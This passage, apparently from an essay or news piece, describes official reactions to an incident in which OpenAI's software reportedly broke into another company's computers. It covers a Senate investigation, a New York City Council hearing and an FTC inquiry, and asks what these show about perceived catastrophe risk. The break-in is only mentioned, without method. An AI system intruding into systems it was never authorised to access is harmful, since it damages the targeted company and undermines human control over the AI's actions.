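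Officials have paid attention. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the break-in, and in October the New York City Council held a hearing on AI risk. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating several AI companies, although Axios reported that its investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. These actions don't show how likely any official thinks a catastrophe is. A senator might investigate because he now fears human extinction, or because a company's software broke into another company's computers, which would be a good reason even if he saw no risk of extinction.
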